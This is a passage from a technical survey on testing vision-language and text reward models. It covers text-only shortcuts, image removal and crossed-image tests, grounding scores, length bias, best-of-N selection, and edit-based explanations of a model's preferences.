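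Suppose the test set has 400 pairs and the text-only model ranks 240 of them correctly. The standard model gets 204 of those 240 right (85%) but only 72 of the other 160 (45%). Its overall accuracy is 69%, which looks mediocre but usable, and its Shortcut-Failure Degradation is 40 points. On the 160 pairs where the text alone favors the wrong response, the standard model does worse than chance, even though it also receives the image.

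Those invented numbers are close to the real averages. Over the six combinations of training set and foreign test set, the measure ranged from 14.2 to 57.5, with a mean of 39.5. The measure would be about zero if the two models' errors were unrelated.

Some of the difference may have a less worrying cause. Two models with the same starting weights and training pairs will tend to fail on the same hard examples, and the text alone is sometimes enough to judge a response, for instance when the response contradicts itself. A high value is therefore good evidence of shared errors, but somewhat weaker evidence that the standard model ignores the image.

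### Training against the shortcut

The text-only model can also help during training. Li, Wen and colleagues train both models side by side and give each pair i the weight

wᵢ = L_text,i / (L_i + L_text,i)

where L_i is the standard model's Bradley-Terry loss on the pair and L_text,i is the text-only model's. The standard model then minimizes the average of wᵢ · L_i. The weights themselves pass no gradient, and after training the developer discards the text-only model, so scoring costs no more than before.

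Take two pairs for which the standard model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.80, a loss of 0.22. In the first, the text-only model gives it 0.95. Its loss is 0.05, and the pair's weight is 0.05 / 0.27, or about 0.19. In the second, the text-only model gives it 0.30. Its loss is 1.20, and the weight is about 0.84. The second pair, which the text does not settle, counts about four and a half times as much. (A mislabeled pair that both models find equally hard gets a weight of 0.5, so the method also pays more attention to some annotation errors than to easy pairs.)

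Average accuracy across datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5, while accuracy within datasets fell from 91.4 to 90.2. Shortcut-Failure Degradation decreased in all six combinations. Smaller versions of InternVL2, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points across datasets.

The new models were also better at choosing among 64 candidate answers. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended visual questions that GPT-4o graded, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Using the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V to choose answers lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted one raised it to 44.5.

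### Removing the image

Most people who need to check a reward model did not train it and can't build a text-only counterpart. They can still change the image and score the same responses again. The easiest change is to remove the image from the input.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, using judges that write a verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench. No judge lost more than about 4 points, and they describe the judges as nearly blind to images. After the correction for guessing, that description is fair for MLLM-as-a-Judge, where GPT-4o keeps 94% of its above-chance accuracy. On VL-RewardBench it keeps 71%, so the image contributes more than the 3.2-point drop suggests.

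The result also depends on which pairs the test contains. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o, without the image, mark the more informative response in each pair, meaning the one with more explanation and detail. GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people in 85.3% of cases when they had preferred the more informative response, but in only 26.3% when they had preferred the less informative one. Judges that picked the wrong response often gave the right answer when asked the question directly. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows similar cases, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B and other judges give high scores to fluent responses with miscounted objects or wrong colors.

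The image made more difference to accuracy on pairs where the less informative response was better. Removing the image from ordinary benchmark pairs, where the better response is usually also the more informative one, will therefore understate how much the image can contribute. It's worth reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs.

*LookBack* (2026) points out that removing the image changes the format of the input as well as its content. A reward model trained only on prompts with pictures may return odd scores because the visual tokens are missing. Accuracy can also hide the image's effect, because it depends only on which response wins. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that a model's top answer can stay the same even when its support for that answer has weakened considerably. This is easy to check with a scalar head, so the tester should also record the gap between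 the two responses' scores. If the gap shrinks from 1.4 to 0.2 without the image, the image mattered even though the winner is unchanged.

### Blank and mismatched images

Replacing the picture with a blank one of the same size keeps the format intact, but a blank picture is also an unnatural input, and the kind of blank matters. *Seeing without Looking* degraded images and gave models the option to answer "unknown". A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters chose "unknown" for 9% of heavily blackened images and 78% of images degraded equally with noise. It never chose "unknown" when it was given no image.

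An image from another prompt avoids this problem because it looks like the model's usual input. The two replacements can give quite different results. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested nine models that evaluate reasoning about images. The four proprietary models changed their verdict in 77% of cases with a blank image but only 57% with a wrong one. Four open general-purpose models showed the opposite pattern, changing their verdict in 24% of cases with a blank image and 41% with a wrong one. A model that reacts strongly to a blank image and weakly to a wrong one is responding partly to whether there is an image at all.

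*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) ran both tests on 26 judges that rate a response from 1 to 10. It measures a drop in rating from y to y′ as a share of the largest possible drop, (y − y′) / (y − 1), and counts any rise as zero.

| Judge | Black image | Random image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 |
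| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The average result for a black image is equivalent to a response scoring 8 with its original picture and 6 with the black image. The two LLaVA-Critic models, which their developers trained specifically to evaluate responses, do no better than average, and the larger one does worse than the smaller.

Some of these inputs have no sensible rating. When Lee and colleagues let three of the judges abstain, the judges abstained in 7% to 26% of cases, though the overall results changed little. A scalar head cannot abstain because it always returns a number.

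Another reason that measure doesn't carry over to a scalar head is that it needs a lowest possible score, which a scalar head lacks, and compares scores for different images. Changing the image changes the prompt, which may lower every response's score by, say, 0.5 even if the model hasn't checked any claims against the image. The tester should instead compare the gaps between responses' scores under each image.

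Another weakness of mismatched images is that a model can detect them from the topic alone, as when a picture of a kitchen is paired with an answer about bicycles. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a model to tell an image's own caption from the caption of another image. It reached 99% accuracy but did no better on Multimodal RewardBench than the untrained backbone. They show that this kind of training rewards association with the topic, so an accurate and an inaccurate response on the same topic can get equal scores. A model could therefore pass the mismatched-image test every time without checking details such as the number of bicycles.

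For a reward model that selects among N candidates, *LookBack* describes a useful version of the test that generates the candidates once with the real image, keeps them fixed, and swaps the image only for scoring. The test measures how much of the reward model's gain over random selection disappears after the swap. If random selection gives 50% correct answers, the reward model with the real images 60%, and the reward model with random images 52%, then 80% of the gain depended on the right image.

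### Crossing two images with two responses

A mismatched picture usually makes both responses wrong, so there is no correct ranking to compare the scores with. A better test uses a second picture that makes the losing response right. For example, the first picture could be a photograph of two horses beside a red fence, and the second a copy in which an image editor has turned the fence blue. The fence comes from a caption that Li, Fan and colleagues altered in the same way. The two responses differ in one word, "red" or "blue". Scoring both responses with both pictures gives four numbers, which are invented here for illustration.

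| Image | "red" | "blue" | Gap ("red" minus "blue") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red fence | 1.20 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Fence edited to blue | 1.10 | 0.85 | +0.25 |

The model ranks the pair correctly with the original image, which a benchmark would count as a success. But it still scores "red" higher with the edited image, where "red" is false, so the image did not determine the ranking.

The score for "red" fell from 1.20 to 1.10, but the score for "blue" also fell, by 0.05, although "blue" had just become true. Most of the change is a shift in the level of both scores, which someone who tested only "red" might mistake for evidence that the model had recognized the new color.

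The four scores also show how much the image contributed. Call the gap with the original picture g₁ and the gap with the edited one g₂. Half their sum is the part of the preference that stays the same whichever picture the model sees, and half their difference is the part that follows the picture:

text part = (g₁ + g₂) / 2 = 0.275

image part = (g₁ − g₂) / 2 = 0.025

The model ranks both pictures correctly only if the image part is larger than the absolute value of the text part. Here it is one-eleventh as large. If the second row had been 0.60 for "red" and 1.00 for "blue", the gap would have been −0.40, the image part 0.35 and the text part −0.05, so the model would have ranked both pictures correctly.

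The natural summary over many such sets is the share in which the model ranks the responses correctly for both images. Ye and colleagues score question-answering models this way, using pairs of images for which the same question has different answers. A model that ignores the image gets zero because it has to give the same answer twice. A scalar head that ignores the image would also get zero, because the gap between the responses' scores would be the same for both images.

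A test that requires the winner to change can miss small effects. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) considered a similar rule as a training reward for models that process images and sound. The model would have earned the reward only if its preference reversed when the relevant input changed and stayed the same when the irrelevant input changed. The reward would have been zero every time, because the preference depended far more on the text the model had already written than on the image or sound. The size of the image part still distinguishes a weak effect from none, so a report on a model should include both that size and how often the winner changes.

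Reward models for generated images need this test just as much, but with the roles reversed, because the image is the response. The tester keeps the same two images and changes the prompt from "a red fence" to "a blue fence". *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that no existing model trained on human preferences was good at both predicting preferences and visual reasoning.

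### When the score does not follow the edit

A model that fails a crossed test may ignore the image, or it may use images in general but have missed this edit, perhaps because the fence is small or the new color is unconvincing. Khanbayov and Kurban show how to tell these two cases apart.

They made one visual claim in a written line of reasoning false, then edited the image to make the altered claim true. Their grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after this edit, minus the share that change when they only re-encode the image, which should alter nothing. Verdicts changed in 41% of cases after a real edit and in about 4% after re-encoding, so the models were not reacting to every change in the pixels. They also measured a detection rate, which is how often a model scores the correct text above the altered text when given the original image.

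Llama-3.2-Vision had a detection rate of 100% on one set of science questions but a grounding score of zero. It must have used the image, because the altered claim was as plausible as the true one and only the image could show which was true. The grounding score was zero because the model's verdicts didn't change when the images were edited. Six of the 36 combinations of model and dataset were false alarms of this kind, in which the grounding score wrongly suggested that the model was ignoring the image.

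Under the assumptions of Khanbayov and Kurban, the two measures also give the rate of missed edits:

missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − changes after re-encoding

For VisualPRM-8B, a reward model trained to evaluate reasoning steps, this is roughly 0.85 − 0.57 − 0.03 = 0.25. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model tested, missed 0.14. On the two larger datasets, the typical model acted on only about half the edits whose original it could read. Those datasets have about 100 examples each, so the figures for individual models are rough.

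A user of the crossed test can calculate the detection rate without any extra scoring, because the first row of the table already contains the scores for the original picture. One pair isn't enough, since a model that always scores "red" higher would pass it. The set should contain as many originally blue fences as red ones, so that a model that always favors the same word gets 50%. If a model ranks 90% of the originals correctly but its ranking rarely changes to match the edits, the tester should look at the edits before blaming the model. People should check the edits in any case. For one dataset, Khanbayov and Kurban got only 70% of their edits to work as intended after seven rounds of fixes, and they left that dataset out.

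The test also needs questions whose answers depend on the image. If the prompt shows a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asks for the capital of France, the score for "Paris" should stay the same if the image changes. The same applies when one of the two responses is rude or doesn't answer the question. A low image part is a fault only when the two responses disagree about something visible in the image.

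A model can pass this test and still be poor at selecting answers. Khanbayov and Kurban had each model choose among several candidate answers about charts. VisualPRM-8B had the second-highest grounding score of the nine models, but 42% of the time it picked an answer that contradicted the chart. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose average grounding score was only 0.20, did so 11% of the time.

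## Finding out which reward was learned when benchmark scores agree

Two reward models that each rank 60% of a benchmark's pairs correctly can disagree on up to 80% of the pairs, if one is right wherever the other is wrong. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models reward the same things. In October 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues tested this with scalar heads simple enough to show where such differences come from.

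### A head trained on edited captions

Their backbone is a frozen Qwen3-VL, in sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters (2B to 32B). Training sets only the reward direction w, which has 2,048 weights at 2B. The best layer for the head was four below the top at 2B and twelve below at 8B and 32B. Using a lower layer instead of the last one raised the 4B head's accuracy by 5.8 points.

The training pairs need no annotators, and human labels are used only to choose the layer. The chosen response is a human-written caption, and the rejected one is usually a copy altered by a short program, for example by turning a red fence blue. In one set of 15,000 pairs, 65% of the rejected captions have only a few words swapped, such as colors or numbers. Another 17% end with part of a different caption, 10% have reordered and missing sentences, and 8% belong to another image. The program can make 22,000 pairs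 in ten seconds on one CPU core.

### How the pairs set the direction

With a frozen backbone, training can't change the hidden states, so what the head rewards depends entirely on w. Let d be the hidden state of a chosen caption, averaged over its tokens, minus that of a rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss on this comparison is −log σ(β w·d), where β scales the gap, and developers usually add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to keep the weights small. Setting the gradient of the average loss plus the penalty to zero gives

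w = (β/λ) · average of [σ(−β w·d) · d]

The factor σ(−β w·d) is the probability that the head still assigns to the wrong order. The reward direction is therefore an average of the differences between chosen and rejected captions, in which the comparisons the head finds hardest count most. Li, Fan and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution for a given set of comparisons, β and λ. (Their optimizer, AdamW, doesn't minimize exactly this objective, so the equation explains their trained heads only approximately.)

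Suppose a hidden state has just two features, one for naming the right color and one for naming the right object. Head A learns from pairs that differ only in color 90% of the time and only in the object 10% of the time. Head B learns from the opposite mixture. If every difference has size 1, β = 1, and λ = 0.1, the equation gives head A weights of 1.56 for color and 0.40 for objects, and gives head B the same weights swapped.

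| What the first response gets right | What the second gets right | Gap, head A | Gap, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and object | Object only | +1.56 | +0.40 |
| Color and object | Color only | +0.40 | +1.56 |
| Object only | Color only | −1.16 | +1.16 |

Both heads would score 100% on a benchmark made up of the first two kinds of pair. They would also tie if the benchmark included the third kind and annotators preferred the right object in half of those pairs and the right color in the other half. Yet head A would consistently rank a response with an invented object above one with a wrong color, and head B would do the opposite.

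In one of the paper's experiments, poorly chosen training pairs taught a head the wrong reward. The researchers trained the head to prefer human-written captions over a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and the captions it picked contained more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones. The pairs differed in authorship as well as accuracy, and the head had learned to recognize human authorship, which is useless on a benchmark where a model wrote both responses.

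Optimizer settings mattered far less. The researchers trained 540 heads with different learning rates, values of β and penalties, and choosing among them changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 points.

### Two heads that tie

For their central experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to divide their caption pairs by how much the edit lowered the match score. They trained one 2B head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest, about 15,000 pairs each. The figures below are accuracies in percent. The first row covers general correctness, general preference, knowledge, mathematics and coding.

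| Test | One head | The other head |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer either head. The second head is clearly better for checking image descriptions, while the first may be better for reasoning. If the two results in each row were independent, the hallucination gap would be about 2.9 standard errors. The reasoning gap would be about 1.7, because that category has only 317 pairs, so it could be chance.

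At 4B, the head trained on edits that CLIP detected was better at judging hallucinations (76.5% vs. 72.1%), so it is probably the second head in the table too. The errors it learned from were not necessarily more visible, because CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, and in 43% of the pairs the edit comes after that point, where CLIP can't detect it. The other head's pairs all come from this 43%, so the two heads may differ partly because one learned from edits near the start of a caption and the other from edits near the end.

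Reward models trained on the same pairs can still disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 text reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. The models' accuracy on held-out pairs was almost identical. But on two tasks, summarization and helpful dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

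### Length as a hidden driver

On the safety/bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2B head scores 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%, which shows how much one shortcut can distort an average. The category contains 508 of the 4,711 publicly released pairs, so this difference adds 8.7 points to the 2B head's overall accuracy relative to the 8B head's. The 2B head leads overall, by 70.8% to 65.9%, but the 8B head leads on the five categories in the table above, by 65.8% to 60.2%.

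Li, Fan and colleagues attribute these results to response length. They measured a correlation between score and length of −0.57 at 2B and +0.44 at 8B, so the head tends to favor short responses at 2B and long ones at 8B. The training recipe was meant to prevent this, since about two-thirds of the edits leave the length unchanged. However, the loss also compares each chosen caption with the rejected captions of seven other pairs, and those captions differ in length. Nothing in the objective forces the weight on length to be zero, so its sign can depend on how the backbone represents length.

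The correlations don't prove that length decided the safety/bias pairs. Yasunaga and colleagues print one example, in which the chosen response is "Unclear." and the rejected one is "Poor." A head that favors short responses should score "Poor." higher, but the 2B head gets nearly every pair in the category right. Rejected answers to other questions may be longer, or the heads may be reacting to the word "unclear" itself. Scoring "Unclear." against wrong answers of different lengths would help distinguish these explanations.

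Text reward models also differ in the direction of their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a correct answer almost three times as long. A model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long. All five models showed a length bias. An older model favored the long version, while several newer ones penalized it, sometimes enough to score it below the incorrect answer. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

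### Choosing among a model's own responses

Many developers want a reward model for best-of-N sampling from their own model (the policy). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model is always optimal for this if it ranks every pair correctly. Real reward models make mistakes, so it matters whether they misrank pairs of the policy's own responses, but benchmarks mostly contain other models' responses.

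Benchmark accuracy sometimes predicts success. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had six generative judges choose among eight answers to exam questions with images. The judges' benchmark accuracy correlated with the improvement from their choices at 0.95 for one policy and 0.91 for another. However, six judges is a small sample, and some of the benchmark's pairs come from the same set of exam questions. For text, *RewardBench 2* (2025) also finds that benchmark accuracy is a good guide to best-of-N results, but is not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

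Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relationship among their scalar heads. In one test, two policies answered 500 hard questions 16 times each, and various methods each selected one answer. Majority vote picks the most common answer, and log-likelihood picks the response with the highest probability under the untrained backbone. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Selection method | 2B policy | 8B policy |
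|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Log-likelihood | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B head | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Best possible | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The 8B head is slightly more accurate on VL-RewardBench, but the 2B head selected better answers from the 8B policy. The choice of policy affected results more than the choice of head. The 8B policy often repeated the same wrong answer, so majority vote was only slightly better than random choice, while log-likelihood and both heads clearly beat it. On two standard sets of exam and mathematics questions, where agreement was a better sign of correctness, majority vote beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Log-likelihood did about as well as the 2B head on the 8B policy's answers, so the training added little even there.

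### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Captions can't be put to a vote, so the researchers scored them with CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. CHAIR identifies words for 80 kinds of object, including synonyms, and compares them with the objects that people have labeled or mentioned for that image. One version measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and the other measures the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. If a caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench but the image has no bench, the first version gives one-third and the second counts the caption as hallucinated. Li, Fan and colleagues mainly use the second.

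When the policy wrote one caption by always taking the most probable next word, 37% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, averaged over two policies and two sets of prompts. Using the 8B head to choose among 16 captions gave 40%, although the best possible choice would have given 8%. To find out why, the researchers added altered copies of captions to the candidates, each with one inserted error. Their heads ranked the original above the altered copy at least 93% of the time, so they had learned the task they were trained on. But the difference in score was small compared with the spread among the 16 captions, and detecting an edit did not help the heads find the most accurate caption.

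The researchers then trained a 2B head on the policy's own responses. For each prompt, they paired a correct response with an incorrect one, using CHAIR to judge captions and the known answers to judge responses to questions. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from questions. The new head reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points compared with the single caption, about a sixth of the possible improvement. A version trained without any pairs from the second set of caption prompts still reduced the share on that set by 4.1 points.

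Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the earlier 2B and 8B heads. A developer choosing by this benchmark would have rejected the best head for captions. The trade-off may be avoidable. At 4B, a head trained first on edited captions and then on 2,400 verified pairs scored 69.0%, slightly above the 68.0% of the head trained on edited captions alone. However, the paper gives no caption results for the head trained in two stages.

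CHAIR supplied both the caption labels and the final measurement, so the head may have learned to satisfy CHAIR rather than to prefer accurate captions. Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that the selected captions mention fewer absent objects from the 80 kinds CHAIR checks, not that they are more accurate in general or equally informative. If a caption mentions five bicycles when the image shows three, CHAIR finds no error because bicycles are present. CHAIR also ignores context. In an example from *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a caption calls an empty park a great place for people, and CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination.

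A caption can also score better on CHAIR by mentioning fewer objects. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports caption length and an F1 score alongside CHAIR. The F1 score combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. The same measures would show whether the new head merely selects vaguer captions.

Better selection may not lead to better training. Li, Fan and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the verified pairs, which reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object from 44.6% to 41.4%. Training on randomly chosen pairs of the policy's own responses reduced it to 41.2%.

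### Checks before relying on a benchmark score

A good first step is to compare accuracy by category and note the number of pairs in each. With about 300 pairs, a difference of less than roughly 8 points between two models could easily be chance. It also helps to remove test pairs that overlap with the training data. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs they used overlap with the RLAIF-V training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen them, but had no such lead on the remaining pairs.

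One way to check for length bias is to correlate the reward gap with the length difference within each pair. Comparing raw scores across prompts would mix the effect of length with the arbitrary level of each prompt's scores. Another check is to report accuracy separately for pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. In VL-RewardBench, length differences between chosen and rejected responses are centered on zero, so a model that favors long responses gains on some pairs and loses on others, and its overall accuracy may look normal. A correlation can also arise because longer responses are actually better. The three-answer test of Fein and colleagues avoids this problem by changing the length while keeping the answer correct.

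If two models have equal accuracy, a developer can have both score the same few thousand pairs and read the ones on which they disagree. Sorting these by category, length and type of error can show what each model rewards, as with the color and object heads. With a frozen backbone, extra heads for this comparison are quick to train, since all 540 heads in the optimizer test took about nine GPU-minutes once the hidden states were stored. The comparison can't reveal a shortcut that both models share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors even among reward models from different pretraining runs.

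The most direct test of usefulness is to sample perhaps 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the policy, label them with a reliable check, and compare the reward model's choices with random choice, majority vote and the best possible choice. The share of the available improvement that it achieves is

(reward model − random) / (best possible − random)

For the 8B policy's hard questions, this is 54% for the 2B head and 8% for majority vote. The labels should come from a different check than the one used in training, or the result may only show that the model has learned the training check. A larger N gives the reward model more chances to pick a bad response that it overrates, so N needs testing too. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates results for different values of N from one shared pool of samples, and can choose the N with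 the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over no selection.

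## Explaining one preference by editing the responses

A proposed reason for one of a reward model's preferences can be tested using the model's scores, without access to its weights. The tester edits a response so that only the property named in the reason changes, then compares its score with the original's. The prompt and the picture stay the same, so the arbitrary level of the scores cancels in the difference between the two scores.

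For the photograph of three bicycles, "Three, all leaning against the railing" might score 2.1 and "Five" might score 0.7. The responses differ in the count and in whether they give the location. Changing one property at a time produces two more responses, whose scores are also invented for illustration.

| Count | Without location | With location |
|---|---|---|
| "Five" (wrong) | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| "Three" (right) | 0.9 | 2.1 |

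Correcting the count in the losing response raises its score by only 0.2, while adding the location raises it by 1.1. The longer response would have won even with the wrong count, so the correct count is a poor explanation of the preference.

Real responses differ in many more ways, and it's hard to edit one property without changing others. Most research on the method tries to solve one of these two problems.

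### Fifteen preset reasons

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from a fixed list of 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, verbosity, relevance and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the words in a response that relate to it, then rewrites the response around those words. GPT-4o makes the winning response worse and the losing one better, which gives 30 edited responses per comparison.

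An edit that reverses the preference is a counterfactual. For example, the edited winner may score below the original loser. An edit that leaves the preference unchanged is a semifactual. For example, the winner might still win after being made less clear. Jiang and colleagues treat an attribute as strongly relevant to the preference if editing it produces a counterfactual and weakly relevant if editing it produces a semifactual.

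In one example, two small reward models with the same architecture but different training data compared two answers to a question about a phone number. Both preferred the answer that gave no private information over the one that tried to identify the number's owner. The first model's preference reversed when GPT-4o made the preferred answer worse in appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness or informativeness. Of the five edits that lowered the second model's score most, only those to sensitivity and informativeness reversed its preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had the more trustworthy basis for its choice, which the original scores could not have shown.

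To make a reply less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell" into questions like "What do you mean?" In 110 such cases, five reward models preferred the rude version between 15% and 75% of the time.

Dividing edits into counterfactuals and semifactuals discards useful information, because the label depends on the original gap as well as on the edit. All four single edits in the bicycle example are semifactuals, although the location matters about five times as much as the count. If the gap had been 0.1, almost any edit could have reversed the preference. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that semifactuals include edits that moved the score in the unexpected direction. With a scalar head, it's better to report the change in score as well.

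The method sometimes finds no counterfactual for a response. On two datasets of short responses, it found at least one for both the winner and the loser in 69% and 80% of comparisons. On a dataset with responses of about 800 words, it did so in only 33%.

The edits may also change more than the attribute, because the instructions tell GPT-4o to make the response a better or worse answer to the question as well. An edit for clarity might therefore correct a factual error, and the score could change because of the correction rather than the clarity.

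### Rewriting twice

Language models make unrequested changes even when told to change nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The score of one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so a simple comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

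They solve this by having GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it begins with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite contains typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of the first letter, which is zero.

For a response y that has the property in question, let Re(y, 0) be a rewrite without it and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) a second rewrite that restores it. The estimated effect of the property on the score R is

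effect = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If the response lacks the property, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The effect is the first rewrite's score minus the second's.

Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding 1.0 for its content, 0.3 if its tone is friendly and 0.5 if its formatting is tidy. The response is friendly but untidy, and GPT-4o tidies whatever it rewrites.

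| Version | Friendly | Tidy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 1.3 |
| First rewrite | No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | Yes | 1.8 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2, as if friendliness lowered the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3.

This correction assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the property. Suppose GPT-4o also writes an extra sentence whenever it makes a response friendlier, and that sentence raises the score by 0.2. The second rewrite then scores 2.0, and the estimated effect of friendliness is 0.5 instead of 0.3, because only one of the two rewrites contains the sentence and its effect doesn't cancel.

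Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, the average over many responses converges to the true effect. For a single response, random differences between the two rewrites can still distort the result, so someone explaining one preference should repeat the double rewrite several times and average the results.

One of their real examples shows how much the correction can matter. An informal answer about the controls in shooting games scored 0.117, a longer rewrite scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length would be 0.038 with a single rewrite, which is compared with the original, but it is only 0.007 with the double rewrite, where the two rewrites are compared with each other. The rest of the increase probably came from tidier writing, since the original began without a capital letter and both rewrites had normal capitalization.

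Across several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with double rewriting than when the researchers directly compared long and short responses. Some of the apparent length bias in direct comparisons may therefore come from other differences between the responses. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) similarly tests length bias by comparing a rewritten response with a shortened version of that rewrite.

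The method is cheap enough for routine use, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60. Rewriting twice also provides a check on the rewriter, because the original and the second rewrite should get about the same score. If they don't, the rewriter is changing something else that affects the score.

### Training a model to propose reasons

A preset list can't contain every reason. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the list with a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and writes reasons in its own words. Each reason must name one behavior that a small edit could add or remove.

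They check every reason with two tests. The ADD test inserts the behavior into the lower-scoring response and passes if the score rises. The REMOVE test removes the behavior from the higher-scoring response and passes if the score falls. Before either edit, a language model checks that the behavior distinguishes the two responses and quotes the phrases that show it, so the edits can focus on those phrases.

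For example, one prompt was to sort a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit into predators and prey. A labeled list scored 5.13, and a single sentence scored 1.45. One proposed reason was that the better response "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Adding labels to the sentence raised its score by 1.21, and removing them from the list lowered the list's score by 0.78, so the reason passed both tests.

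The training has two stages:

1. GPT-4o writes reasons for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller model with 4 to 12 billion parameters learns to imitate them.
2. The smaller model proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and each reason goes through both tests. Those that pass both become a preferred answer, and an equal number of those that don't become a rejected answer. The model then trains on these pairs of answers with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

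The trained explainer can propose reasons for a new pair without editing the responses. He and colleagues tested it on 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each. The table shows the percentage of the 4-billion-parameter explainer's reasons that passed both tests for three text reward models.

| Source of the reasons | FsfairX | Skywork 1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21 | 23 | 19 |
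| GPT-4o | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Explainer after stage 1 | 32 | 27 | 38 |
| Explainer after stage 2 | 48 | 41 | 43 |

Training on the test results improves a small explainer enough to outperform GPT-4o, but about half of even the best explainer's reasons fail. The explainer is useful for proposing reasons, but before showing one to users, a team still needs to test it by running the edits on the pair it wants to explain.

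Many of the failed reasons would convince a reader. He et al. showed a judge one reason at a time with both responses and asked which response the reason fitted better. For FsfairX, the judge picked the higher-scoring response 92% of the time. At least four in ten reasons therefore led the judge to the higher-scoring response but failed at least one of the tests.

The comparison with contrastive explanations may be somewhat unfair. The instructions for the ADD edit forbid correcting mistakes or adding facts, which makes it hard to add a broad attribute such as correctness or informativeness. Some reasons that cite such attributes may have failed because the rewriter couldn't make the edit.

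The pass rates may also be too high, since a reason passes if the scores move in the right directions by any amount. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a worthless reason would pass both tests 25% of the time. He and colleagues don't report a pass rate for irrelevant edits, so it's unclear how many passes are due to luck.

### Reading the changes in score

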